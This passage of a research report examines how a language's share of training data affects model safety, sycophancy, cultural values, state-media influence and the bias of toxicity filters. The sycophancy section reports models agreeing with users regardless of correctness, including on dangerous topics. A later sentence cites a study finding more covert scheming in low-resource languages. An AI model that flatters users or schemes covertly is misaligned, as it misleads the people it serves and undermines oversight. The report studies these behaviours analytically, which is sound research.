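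One model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%, but the institutes don't disclose which is which. Results in every language were within about 10–15% of the English ones, and Mandarin, Japanese and Swahili all lagged behind English. Both models were weakest at resisting manipulation, and in Japanese, Korean and Swahili at least one of them gave acceptable answers to only about half of the prompts that tested this. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points on the same kind of harm, so the choice of model could matter more than the choice of language. On privacy, English scored below the best of the other languages, by about 8 points in one model and 14 in the other.

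*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) found much larger differences. It tested three open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages, grouped by their share of Common Crawl. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with more than 1% of the crawl, 78.9% in those with 0.1% to 1%, and 43.9% in those with less than 0.1%. They seldom refused harmless requests in any group, so the drop wasn't simply a general decline in refusals.

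Gemma 2 9B had very different results in this study and the MultiJail repeat. Between high- and low-resource languages, its refusal rate fell by 24 points in this study, while its rate of unsafe answers rose by only 0.7 points in the MultiJail repeat. The choice of languages probably explains part of the difference. The MultiJail repeat's low-resource languages were Bengali, Javanese and Swahili, which each have tens of millions of speakers or more. The low-resource group used by Aziz and colleagues includes Swahili, but also Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. The scoring also differs. A muddled reply to a harmful request probably counts as a failure when researchers count refusals, but as a success when they count unsafe answers. The claim that the gap has closed is therefore well supported only for some frontier models in a few fairly large languages.

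### How reliable the grading is

Checking thousands of answers by hand is slow, so researchers often have another model grade them. In the joint exercise, people checked the automated grades and disagreed with 18.9% of them in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, they disagreed with 5% or less. Most often, the tested model opened with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the automated grader passed the answer because of the warning.

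Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025) expect automated graders to be less reliable in languages with little data, as they write in *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*. They work for Cohere, a company that develops multilingual models. The joint exercise only partly supports their view, because Japanese had the most disagreement and Swahili was among the languages with the least. A grader's accuracy in one language is evidently a poor guide to its accuracy in another. Aziz and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to label refusals, compared 600 of its labels with human ones, and found that they matched 92.5% of the time. The model tended to overcount refusals, so the true refusal rates were probably somewhat lower than reported.

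Human grading has problems too. Canada's team, which judged the Cantonese answers, noticed that one prompt treated copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as a copyright violation, although the poem is out of copyright in Canada. Most languages had few graders, and the main results come from a single run, so differences of a few points between languages may mean nothing.

### Refusal inside the model

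A model can answer a harmful request because it doesn't detect the harm, or despite detecting it. Researchers can't tell which happened from the reply alone, so some examine the model's internals.

As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, averaged these lists over harmful English prompts and over harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other. The result, called the refusal direction, shows how the model's internal state shifts when an English prompt is harmful. They did the same in Twi, which is spoken in Ghana, and in Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Their measure of transfer is

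retained signal = 100 × (r_en · r_x) ÷ (r_en · r_en),

where r_en is the English difference, r_x is the difference in the other language, and the dot multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. At 100%, harmful prompts in the other language shift the state along the English direction as far as English ones do. At zero they don't shift it along that direction at all, and a negative figure means that they shift it the opposite way.

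The researchers built a dataset called LoDNA, in which native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful questions and then rewrote them to suit local culture. They report the measure for 12 pairings of model and language, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. With the plain translations, 11 of the 12 pairings kept less than 10% of the English signal, and six were negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27% (4.73 ÷ 17.32). The culturally adapted questions gave similar results, so unfamiliar cultural references can't be the main problem. The models' estimated probability of starting a standard refusal was only about 1%, though this estimate misses refusals in unexpected words or in another language.

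Aziz and colleagues did find a usable signal. They took the direction from ten high-resource languages together and scored each prompt by its position along that direction. In most of the 23 languages, a random harmful prompt had more than an 85% chance of outscoring a random harmless one, compared with 50% for guessing, and even the weakest results were far above chance. But harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages, and the models often failed to refuse them there. When the researchers artificially strengthened the signal, the models refused many of the prompts they had missed, but not all.

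These findings are hard to reconcile. Both studies cover Amharic and Swahili in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, yet Oppong and colleagues found slightly negative signals in both languages, meaning that harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones. The studies used different prompts and layers, and a direction drawn from ten languages may leave out features peculiar to English. The positive result from Aziz and colleagues is more informative because it shows that the model can often distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in a language where it seldom refuses them, while failing to find a signal along the English direction doesn't prove that the model has none.

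### Agreeing with the user

Safety also includes willingness to contradict a user. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right, in six open-weight models and 38 languages. They gave each model a prompt with two ready-made replies, one that agreed and one that disagreed or refused, and recorded which reply the model rated as more probable per token. These are the percentages in which it favoured agreement:

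| Model | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Languages nearly absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1 | 31.5 | 35.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3 | 42.5 | 45.2 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3 | 46.6 | 55.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0 | 52.8 | 57.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0 | 26.9 | 39.2 |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5 | 19.5 | 56.8 |

A model that couldn't tell the two replies apart would score around 50%, and most of the models move towards that figure in languages with less training data. Much of the increase may therefore come from failing to tell the replies apart rather than from a stronger bias towards agreement. That can't easily explain the worst cases, in which several models favoured agreement more than 70% of the time on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao. The gap between languages was about as large on dangerous topics as on harmless ones, so safety training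 gave speakers of these languages no extra protection on the topics where they most needed it.

Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, an Indian model, had almost no gap between high- and low-resource languages. Shah and colleagues attribute this to tokenizers that cut Indian scripts into fewer pieces, and call the evidence causal. But they also report that Sarvam-M had training data aimed at Indian languages, and they never changed one factor while holding the other constant. The comparison does show that a developer can close the gap in a chosen group of languages by working on it, though both models still did much worse in languages outside that group.

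### Pretraining or post-training

If a model has seen too little Khmer in pretraining to understand a harmful request in Khmer, it has little chance of refusing for the right reason. If it understands the request but learned to refuse mainly from English examples, a failure to refuse comes from post-training, not the pretraining mix.

Lemofouet and colleagues report that several studies identify pretraining coverage as the main bottleneck. In the most relevant one, Shen and colleagues (2024) found that safety training mainly helped in languages already well represented in pretraining. If so, adding safety examples in a language with little pretraining data achieves little. Refusals also fall steadily as a language's share of Common Crawl shrinks, which fits this explanation. But a shortage of post-training examples would explain that pattern almost as well, since languages with little web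 text usually have few of those too.

Other evidence points to post-training. Mandarin and Japanese have plenty of text, yet both lagged behind English in the joint exercise. Aziz and colleagues found many cases where the model detected harm but still didn't refuse. Peppin and colleagues describe instruction-training datasets as almost entirely English. Oppong and colleagues concede that models of the size they tested had no explicit safety training in African languages, so those models' failures can't show whether such training would work.

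None of these studies varied both pretraining and post-training. To separate their effects, researchers could train otherwise identical models on either a small or a large amount of Swahili text, then give half of each group safety examples in Swahili as well as English, and the other half examples in English only. If the Swahili examples worked equally well in both groups, post-training would be the bottleneck. If they worked only after more Swahili pretraining, the pretraining mix would matter too. The test is affordable with small models, though the results might not hold for frontier ones.

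The most plausible explanation for now is that safety training works in a language only if the model has learned enough of it in pretraining. Small models probably understand too little Twi for safety training to work. When a model does understand a language well enough, as with Japanese and Korean, the developer's post-training seems to determine how safe it is in that language. Some models probably understand Swahili well enough, while others don't.

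### Consequences for rules about the mix

If pretraining is the bottleneck, a rule requiring more training text in a language would at least address the cause. The rule would have to cover the amount and quality of that text, not just its share of the training data. For the smallest languages, it might require text that doesn't exist.

If the bottleneck is post-training, requiring a minimum share of pretraining text for each language would not address it. A regulator could instead require a developer to test safety in every language it offers and fix the problems it finds, which the regulator could do without knowing the language mix. The fixes may also need fairly little data. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study by Paul and colleagues (2025) in which 40,000 carefully filtered Hindi examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. Finding people to write and check examples can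 still be difficult. A Cohere project had 35 volunteers for Burmese, but their contributions suddenly stopped when civil war broke out in Myanmar.

A rule that covers only pretraining might even make a model more dangerous. More text in a language makes the model better at answering requests in it, including harmful ones, and refusals may not improve at the same rate. Oppong and colleagues saw Mistral comply with a harmful request in coherent, grammatical Swahili. Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), whom Lemofouet and colleagues cite, found that training a finished model on a new language could weaken its existing safeguards even when the new text was harmless. Anyone who adds a language should therefore repeat the safety tests in the old languages as well as the new one.

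Peppin and colleagues recommend that governments fund open safety tests, long-term annotation and computing power, and encourage developers to report which languages they support and how well. Their recommendations don't include a minimum share of training data for any language. That seems right given the evidence on safety alone, which supports testing more strongly than a quota.

### Languages and harms without tests

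The tests above cover well under 100 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. The widest test of closed frontier models covers ten languages, three of them low-resource. None of these studies tested whether GPT, Claude or Gemini refuses reliably in Amharic, Hausa, Khmer, Twi or Yoruba, where small open-weight models did badly. Lemofouet and colleagues found only a few safety benchmarks for African languages, including one that measures refusals in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala. Their review covers only papers in English, so it may have missed local work.

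Coverage of harms is just as patchy. The joint exercise left out self-harm, hate speech and dangerous medical advice. *ROK-FORTRESS* examines in detail whether models help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but only in English and Korean. The studies mostly used single written requests, so they provide little evidence about long or spoken conversations. They also seldom tested sentences that mix two languages, although many people in multilingual countries talk this way.

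Translated tests can miss dangers that don't arise in English. Lemofouet and colleagues cite Inuwa-Dutse (2025), who found that GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, described toxic local products as safe for people when asked in Hausa. A test-writer working from an English list of harms would be unlikely to ask about those products.

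## Which values and politics come with a language's text

People who want more Korean or Yoruba in the training data usually want good grammar, but they also expect the model's answers to contain more information about Korea or Yoruba life and to reflect a little more of how people there see things. There is fairly good evidence that text in a language carries local facts, but much weaker evidence that it carries local values. The politics in a language's text may reflect the views of its speakers or of whoever controls publishing.

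### Comparing models with opinion surveys

Researchers most often measure cultural fit by comparing a model's answers with the World Values Survey, which asks representative samples in dozens of countries about religion, family, work and politics. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) did this in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese in *Multilingual != Multicultural*. They asked each model to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic, and a second model labelled the imagined replies as for or against. They then calculated how closely the topics' order of popularity matched the order in the real survey, where a score of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

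Models that are better at a language don't always match its speakers' opinions more closely. Among Google's Gemma models, the better ones matched more closely in all four languages (English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese). Among three OpenAI models, this pattern was clear only in English, and in Dutch the more capable models matched less closely. When answering in Dutch, five of the six models were closer to American opinion than to Dutch opinion. Three showed the same bias towards American opinion in Danish, and none did in Portuguese.

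The models' best scores were only about 0.4, while most of the countries in the study correlate with each other at 0.7 to 0.95. When a model fits every country this poorly, it's hard to tell which country it fits best. The models also gave contradictory answers from one run to the next, and a model's consistency predicted its cultural fit better than its language ability did.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured how much of a model's apparent position is noise. They put ten survey questions to 12 models, using 30 versions of the instructions and repeated runs, and calculated

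noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across runs + spread across wordings) ÷ spread between models.

In 49 of 117 valid pairings of model and question, chance and wording affected the answer more than the choice of model did. A friendlier or more combative tone moved one model by up to 2.4 units on a widely used map of world values, about the distance between some countries.

The ratio tests whether the survey can tell models apart, so it would also be high if all the models had similar values. But the map positions give another reason for doubt. Two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 were more than 4.5 units apart on the traditional-to-secular axis, which the language mix can't easily explain because the company presumably trained them on much the same text. All ten models with a usable position, including the Chinese ones, fell in the self-expression half of the map, which the researchers read as a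 Western bias. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) likewise found that its models matched the United States best, by a wide margin.

A model can match a country's average opinion and still misrepresent the country. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026), which used survey data from 14 countries, found that models matched national averages more closely but reflected less of the diversity within each country. For example, a model could reproduce average Nigerian opinion but not the disagreements among Nigerians.

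### Testing local knowledge

Facts are easier to check than values. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 1,064 questions in 11 languages. Native speakers wrote the questions from local sources, on subjects such as history, customs, beliefs and idioms. Some of the researchers were at ByteDance. The scores below combine accuracy on all questions with accuracy on the questions a model tried to answer.

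| Model | English | Chinese | Korean | Japanese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.9 | 56.8 | 73.9 | 52.8 | 71.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.8 | 44.5 | 62.4 | 48.0 | 58.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.1 | 43.9 | 56.4 | 35.5 | 51.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.4 | 11.3 | 62.8 | 42.0 | 16.9 |
| Doubao 2.0 Pro | 53.3 | 55.7 | 34.0 | 27.6 | 30.9 |

Doubao, ByteDance's model, scores nearly as high as Gemini in Chinese but little more than half as high as GPT-5.5 in Korean and Thai. This fits the idea that models gain more local knowledge in the languages their developers focus on. Comparing one model's scores across languages is less reliable. For example, most of these models do better in Thai than in Japanese partly because the Thai questions were easier.

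Claude Opus 4.7's score of 11.3 in Chinese probably has little to do with knowledge. The previous version scored 43.9, and one update is unlikely to have erased most of what the model knew about China. Across all languages, Opus 4.7 declined to answer 38.8% of questions and got 64.5% of the rest right, second only to Gemini. A change in how readily a model guesses can therefore look like a gap in cultural knowledge.

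English text can't supply most of this knowledge. An audit found direct English evidence for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions. In a small side test, a French-oriented model with 1.7 billion parameters correctly answered 11 of the 84 French questions (13.1%), while a general model of the same size answered three (3.6%). This difference is suggestive but not conclusive.

Knowledge tests don't measure how a model uses its knowledge. A model could identify every Thai mourning custom and still give a grieving Thai family tactless advice. Chen and colleagues treat local knowledge as necessary but not sufficient for cultural fit. Their test also leaves out Arabic, Hindi and Swahili.

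### Asking the same question in two languages

Researchers can also ask a model the same question in two languages and compare the answers. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) translated all the answers into English, and a second model could still usually match them to the culture of the original language, so the choice of language had changed the content as well as the wording. But a worse answer in Telugu may mean either that the model knows little about Telugu culture or only that its Telugu is poor.

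Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to separate the two explanations. They gave about 80 models general questions and questions about local culture, each in English and in one of 13 other languages. They then calculated

knowledge gap = (local-language score − English score on cultural questions) − (local-language score − English score on general questions).

The second bracket measures how much worse the model does in the language overall, so subtracting it should leave any advantage the language gives specifically on questions about its own culture. The scores are in log-odds, so a gain of 0.7 raises a 50% chance of a right answer to about 67%.

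| Languages, from least to most digital text | General questions | Cultural questions | Knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

Models performed better in languages with more text, but the knowledge gap didn't grow with the amount of text. Giving a language a larger share of the training data may therefore help mainly by making the model fluent enough to use what it has already learned about a place. The gap was wider for models built in the region, by 0.70 in Chinese, 0.60 in Arabic and 0.30 in French. The language mix or local post-training could explain that difference.

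Translation errors can widen the measured knowledge gap. The general questions came from a translated English test, while the cultural questions started in the local language and the researchers translated them into English. Any loss in translation therefore lowers the local-language score on the general questions and the English score on the cultural ones. Native speakers screened the translations of the cultural questions, which should limit the problem. The advantage of regional models is more reliable evidence, because every model was tested on the same translations.

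### Changing the mix itself

Finished models differ in far more than their language mix. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) avoided this problem by training 40 small models that differed only in their training text and random starting point. They trained some only on English and the others on English plus one of eight languages: Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German.

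The researchers then measured where 1,000 English concepts lay between 50 pairs of opposites. For example, a model might place "wedding dress" nearer to "red" or to "white". Internal dimensions are numbered differently in different models, so the researchers first rotated one model's representations to match the other's on 3,000 common words, then compared the remaining words. They subtracted the average difference between English-only models with different random starts.

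The second language shifted the English concepts by more than chance in all 32 comparisons, although the estimates for some languages were imprecise. When both models were trained on the same amount of English, the median shift beyond chance was 0.16 or 0.18, depending on whether they were trained on the same documents. When both had the same total training, so the bilingual model got half as much English, it was 0.53 or 0.32. Much of the effect of replacing English with another language may therefore come from training on less English.

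This is causal evidence that the mix changes the associations inside a model, but it is not direct evidence about values, because the models were not asked for opinions. They were also small, with 310 million parameters and at most about 100 million tokens of training text. A better test would train larger models on different mixes, give them identical post-training, and compare their answers with surveys.

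Post-training can also counteract the effect of the language mix. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the emergency phone number or the legal drinking age, without naming a country. In languages other than English, the models gave the American answer in about 50% of responses, although it would have been correct in only about 26% of cases. Instruction-tuned models gave the American answer more often than their untuned versions, which had the same pretraining mix.

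This bias is fairly harmless when the model gives a correct local answer and adds the American one, as it did in 17.5% of responses. In another 6.5%, it replaced the local answer entirely with the American one. Tuned models tend to list more possibilities, usually including the United States.

*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) concludes that models reflect their creators' values in both English and Chinese, and suggests that post-training is the more likely cause. But its scores don't consistently separate American models from Chinese ones. On one set of statements in English, the American Llama and the Chinese DeepSeek both scored 1.09 for long-term orientation, while the American GPT and the Chinese Qwen both scored 0.18.

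### From state media to a chatbot's answers

A language's share of the training data doesn't show who wrote the text. In *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature* in May, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced Chinese government messaging from newspapers into training data and looked for its effects on models.

The researchers compared the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl, with 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They call both sources state-coordinated media. They counted a document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of the articles.

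About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Among documents mentioning political leaders or institutions, the match rate ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still keep most of this text. CulturaX's developers had already removed duplicates, but that evidently doesn't catch partial copying.

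The paper puts the matched share at about 41 times that of Chinese Wikipedia. This figure counts matched text anywhere on the web but only counts Wikipedia pages on Wikipedia's own site, leaving out copies on other sites. When the researchers also matched Wikipedia by its text, which is a fairer comparison, the ratio was 12 to 1, still a striking imbalance.

Commercial developers don't disclose their training data, so the researchers looked for traces of the same text in GPT and Claude models. They gave each model the first 10 words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media. The models completed 3% to 10% of these phrases almost exactly, at least as often as they did phrases typical of other Chinese web text. The models' training data therefore probably included such material, but this doesn't show that it changed the opinions they express.

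The researchers tested for an effect using Llama 2, an open-weight model with 13 billion parameters that had seen little Chinese. They continued its pretraining on scripted news, on other news from state-controlled media on similar topics, or on general Chinese web text without the matched documents. They then gave all versions the same English post-training.

After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese, compared with the 50% expected if the training had no effect. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original answered yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democracy. The effect also spread to other languages, mostly those that share characters with simplified Chinese, such as Japanese.

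This step shows cause and effect, because the researchers chose the text and compared the results. General Chinese web text also made answers more favourable, though less so than scripted news. A larger share of Chinese text may therefore shift a model's politics somewhat, even if the developer removes every recognisable piece of state media.

The experiment differed from ordinary training in the concentration and timing of the scripted text. CulturaX contains nearly 500 times as many matching documents as the 6,400 in the experiment, but they are spread among some 186 million others. The experiment also added the scripted articles late in Llama's training, when new text tends to have more influence. It shows that such text can change a model, but not how much it has changed any commercial model.

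### Commercial models and the 37-country audit

The study then asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, translated to hide their original language. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. With another model as judge, the figure for China ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. Questions from real users about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party produced the same pattern.

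The language of the question clearly causes this difference, since the researchers changed only the language. The role of state media is an inference. Ordinary Chinese writers may also describe their government more favourably than English-language writers do, and a developer's post-training may differ between the languages. The Llama experiment makes the state media explanation plausible but doesn't rule out the other two.

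Waight and colleagues also tested whether the pattern extended beyond China. They chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their main language's speakers, and asked four GPT and Claude models nearly 5,000 questions about those countries' leaders and institutions. The less free a country's press, the more favourable the models' answers tended to be in its own language compared with English.

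This result is correlational, and countries with a controlled press also differ from the others in wealth and in how much they publish online. But the trend didn't appear when the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages, so these languages don't simply produce more favorable answers about every government. The original trend also held when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese instead of English for comparison.

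The models in the paper are now old, but Messing, one of its authors, has repeated the main tests on current ones. He found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers across 38 countries. Every current model he tested was still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. DeepSeek V4 Pro was highly favourable in both languages, which suggests that a developer's choices, or the rules it works under, can matter more than the language of the question.

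Governments may shape what chatbots say without intending to. In UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say*, study co-author Margaret Roberts says the findings aren't evidence that AI companies set out to please governments, or that those governments controlled their media with chatbots in mind. But she adds that language models now give powerful actors a new reason to plan what they publish online.

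### Choosing sources as well as shares

If a developer doubles the Chinese-language share of its training data by taking more text from the same crawl, it will take in roughly twice as much state-coordinated text. If it gets the extra text from Chinese-language publishers in Taiwan or Singapore instead, the politics of that text will probably be quite different. A rule that sets only a percentage would allow either approach.

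Even ready-made corpora differ in how much Chinese state-coordinated media they contain. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the study's website, reports a match rate of 2.1% in mC4, one of the collections inside CulturaX, compared with 1.64% overall. A developer that picks a corpus for its size or convenience is therefore also making a small political choice.

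Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence on a model when it publishes a lot of text with consistent wording, in a language that is scarce in training data and spoken mainly in one country. English has publishers in dozens of countries, which dilutes the influence of any one government, but Turkmen doesn't have that protection. If the government controls the media that produce most of the available Turkmen text, a larger Turkmen share mainly adds more government-controlled text to the training data, and Turkmen speakers may have had almost no say in what that text contains.

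Paywalls make the imbalance worse because independent newspapers need income and increasingly block crawlers, while state media can afford to give their articles away. A developer could offset this by paying for independent journalism, though in some languages there may be little to buy.

Filtering has its own risks. *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's developers removed text reflecting specifically American views from DeepSeek-V2's training data, and that the model then did worse on tests of how well it matched American values. A company can filter out Washington's messaging as easily as Beijing's, and outsiders would struggle to detect either. Filters may also remove speech by minorities, and a government that builds its own model can choose sources that suit it.

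Official text isn't always propaganda. In a smaller test involving 41 vaccination schedules, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health agencies influence models in the same way. Most people would want a model to repeat their country's schedule correctly. Deleting everything a government publishes would remove useful information along with propaganda, so developers have to judge sources by topic and reliability.

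### One language, many countries

Even with independent sources, a language's share can hide large differences between the places where people speak it. The Spanish share covers about 20 countries. In tests by Mor-Lan and colleagues, answers in Spanish favoured the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina over Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. Answers in French favoured France over Haiti, Congo and Mali, and answers in English favoured the United States over South Africa, New Zealand and Australia.

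Countries with larger populations generally got more attention, but population on a logarithmic scale explained only 41% of the variation between countries. Wealth and the amount people publish online may account for some of the rest. Adding more French text in the same proportions would probably leave Haiti's share of the attention about the same.

A language can have a large share of training data without models learning much about every country that uses it. English is Nigeria's official language and has by far the largest share of most corpora. *NaijaFacts* (2026) tested eight models on the same 100 questions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. Even in English, accuracy was about 30 points lower for Nigeria than for the other two countries. When the questions were in Yoruba, accuracy fell by 9 points for Nigeria and by 22 to 24 points for the others, presumably because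 the models knew less about Nigeria to begin with. More Yoruba text might help models with the language, but they also need more text about Nigeria, much of which could be in English.

The same thing happens within a single country. *CARTE* (2026), a test of knowledge about France, found that models answered questions about the Paris region and national matters better than questions about other regions. Models built specifically for French were not systematically better at regional vocabulary than general models of the same size. A Breton or Provençal user may gain little from a larger share of French in the training data if the additional text comes mostly from Paris.

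Developers could track where text comes from as well as its language. For *MAPLE* (2026), Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos trained models from scratch on English-language news from four continents. Models trained on one continent's news predicted text from that continent better than text from the others, though all of it was in English. They also trained models on news from all four continents, with or without a label giving each article's web address, country and continent.

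They then asked questions whose answers vary by country, and told every model which country was meant. With 3 billion parameters, the model trained without labels adjusted its answers correctly for 21.4% of the pairs of countries, and the model trained with labels did so for 24.1%. The gain was small, and both models still failed on about three-quarters of the pairs. But the labels are easy to add, because web corpora often keep the address of each page. A developer could use the same addresses to publish its mix by country as well as by language, so a Nigerian reader could see how much of the English came from Nigeria.

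## Where safety and cultural representation conflict

Text from a community contains its slang, insults and taboos as well as its local knowledge. A model needs some of that text to understand the people who wrote it, but a developer worried about safety will want to remove the most offensive parts. Safety and representation can also conflict when the developer decides how soon to release a model that has improved in a language, and what the model should refuse to say in it.

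### Filters that mistake dialect for abuse

The best-known evidence comes from the English web corpus C4. Its makers removed every page containing any word on a list originally meant to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) found that this removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of pages in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of pages in White-aligned English. In a sample of the removed pages, only 31% were in topic groups that were mainly sexual, while others were about medicine, law or politics.

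Newer filters mostly score whole passages instead of looking for single words. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 of them and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American English than White mainstream English. For the same paper, three native speakers checked C4 pages that a dialect detector had labelled African American English. Among pages where the detector's confidence was at least 90%, they recognised the dialect in only 23%. Many of the mislabelled pages were lists of search terms or artists' names. The 2021 study and the test of 16 filters both used this detector, so some of the text they counted as removed dialect was probably junk.

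Putting the same content into several dialects avoids this problem. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested filters that screen requests to image generators this way. One filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. Its error rate barely changed for Indian English and fell for Jamaican English. Another filter missed more toxic prompts when they were in dialect. A filter that interpreted these dialects correctly would make fewer mistakes of both kinds, so the same fix would improve both safety and representation here.

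Filters also flag text about some groups more often than text about others. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four training-text filters on English sentences from Common Crawl. Two linguistics students then judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged. The researchers chose many of the 500 because automated systems disagreed on them, so the figure for ordinary web text may be lower. They also report that, among sentences flagged by at least one of the four filters, C4's word list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. These percentages don't show how much text about each group a developer would lose overall, because they leave out sentences that no filter flagged.

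All of this evidence is about English. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns that detectors can also apply English-centred norms to other languages and misread dialect or reclaimed slurs in them, but nobody seems to have published a comparable audit of training filters in Hausa, Thai or Tamil. Many languages may have no filter. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report of an open Swiss model, describes toxicity filters for nine languages (English, seven other European languages and Chinese). In each language, the developers removed the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores. If only 1% of a language's documents are toxic, at least four-fifths of those removed are harmless, and if 10% are toxic, at least half of the toxic documents stay in.

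A developer could check its filters by paying native speakers to read a few hundred removed pages in each language. Even a tested filter would remove some text by mistake, and that loss would matter more for a small language, which has less text than English. But much of the present conflict comes from using filters on kinds of language they were never tested on.

### Whether usefulness arrives before safety

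Researchers have largely not tested the worry that extra text in a language will make a model better at giving harmful answers before it gets better at refusing. No published study seems to have raised a language's share of pretraining data in steps and measured both usefulness and safety at each step. The closest evidence comes from models that developers have adapted to a region.

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) is a three-part safety test in English and seven Southeast Asian languages: Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. The first part, which is general, uses English safety tests that were machine-translated and then corrected by native speakers. For the second part, native speakers wrote pairs of safe and harmful requests about local topics. The third part contains requests for articles or instructions that promote things people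 in a given country are not supposed to do.

The researchers used it to compare ordinary models with SEA-LION models, which are adapted to the region's languages by AI Singapore, a national research programme. The table shows the percentage of safe answers in those languages before and after adaptation.

| Original model | General requests | Local topics | Promoting local taboos |
|---|---|---|---|
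| Gemma 2 9B | 91.8 → 90.1 | 72.1 → 81.3 | 76.4 → 83.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.6 → 94.2 | 70.9 → 80.9 | 83.0 → 90.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 95.2 → 94.3 | 84.7 → 83.8 | 88.8 → 87.4 |

Two of the three models became much safer on local requests, and the third became about one point less safe on everything. That small decline means little, partly because Gemma 3 27B itself graded the answers in the last two columns. The adapted models also had different post-training, which may explain the safety gains instead of the extra regional text. Still, if more text in a language usually made models more dangerous in that language, the adapted models should have scored worse on safety.

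Regional text may even help a model judge harm. When Tasawong and colleagues told three models to consider local norms while classifying requests about taboos, SEA-LION's score in the regional languages rose by 7.3 points, while Llama 3.3's fell by 2.7 and GPT-4o's by 1.5. *LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage* (2026) also found more scheming (covert pursuit of the model's own aims) in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. This is a correlation, and poor translation of the test instructions could explain part of it.

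Some evidence supports the worry. As reported earlier, training a finished model on harmless text in a new language can weaken its safeguards. *BYOL* (2026), which describes a method for adding low-resource languages, found that merging the adapted model with the original helped preserve safety behaviour learned in English, but warned that merging probably won't guarantee safety in the new language.

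*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) found that standard safety training transferred refusals to Hausa more easily than the language skill needed to refuse well. A model that refuses a question because it can't understand it may look safe on a test, but it doesn't help the person asking.

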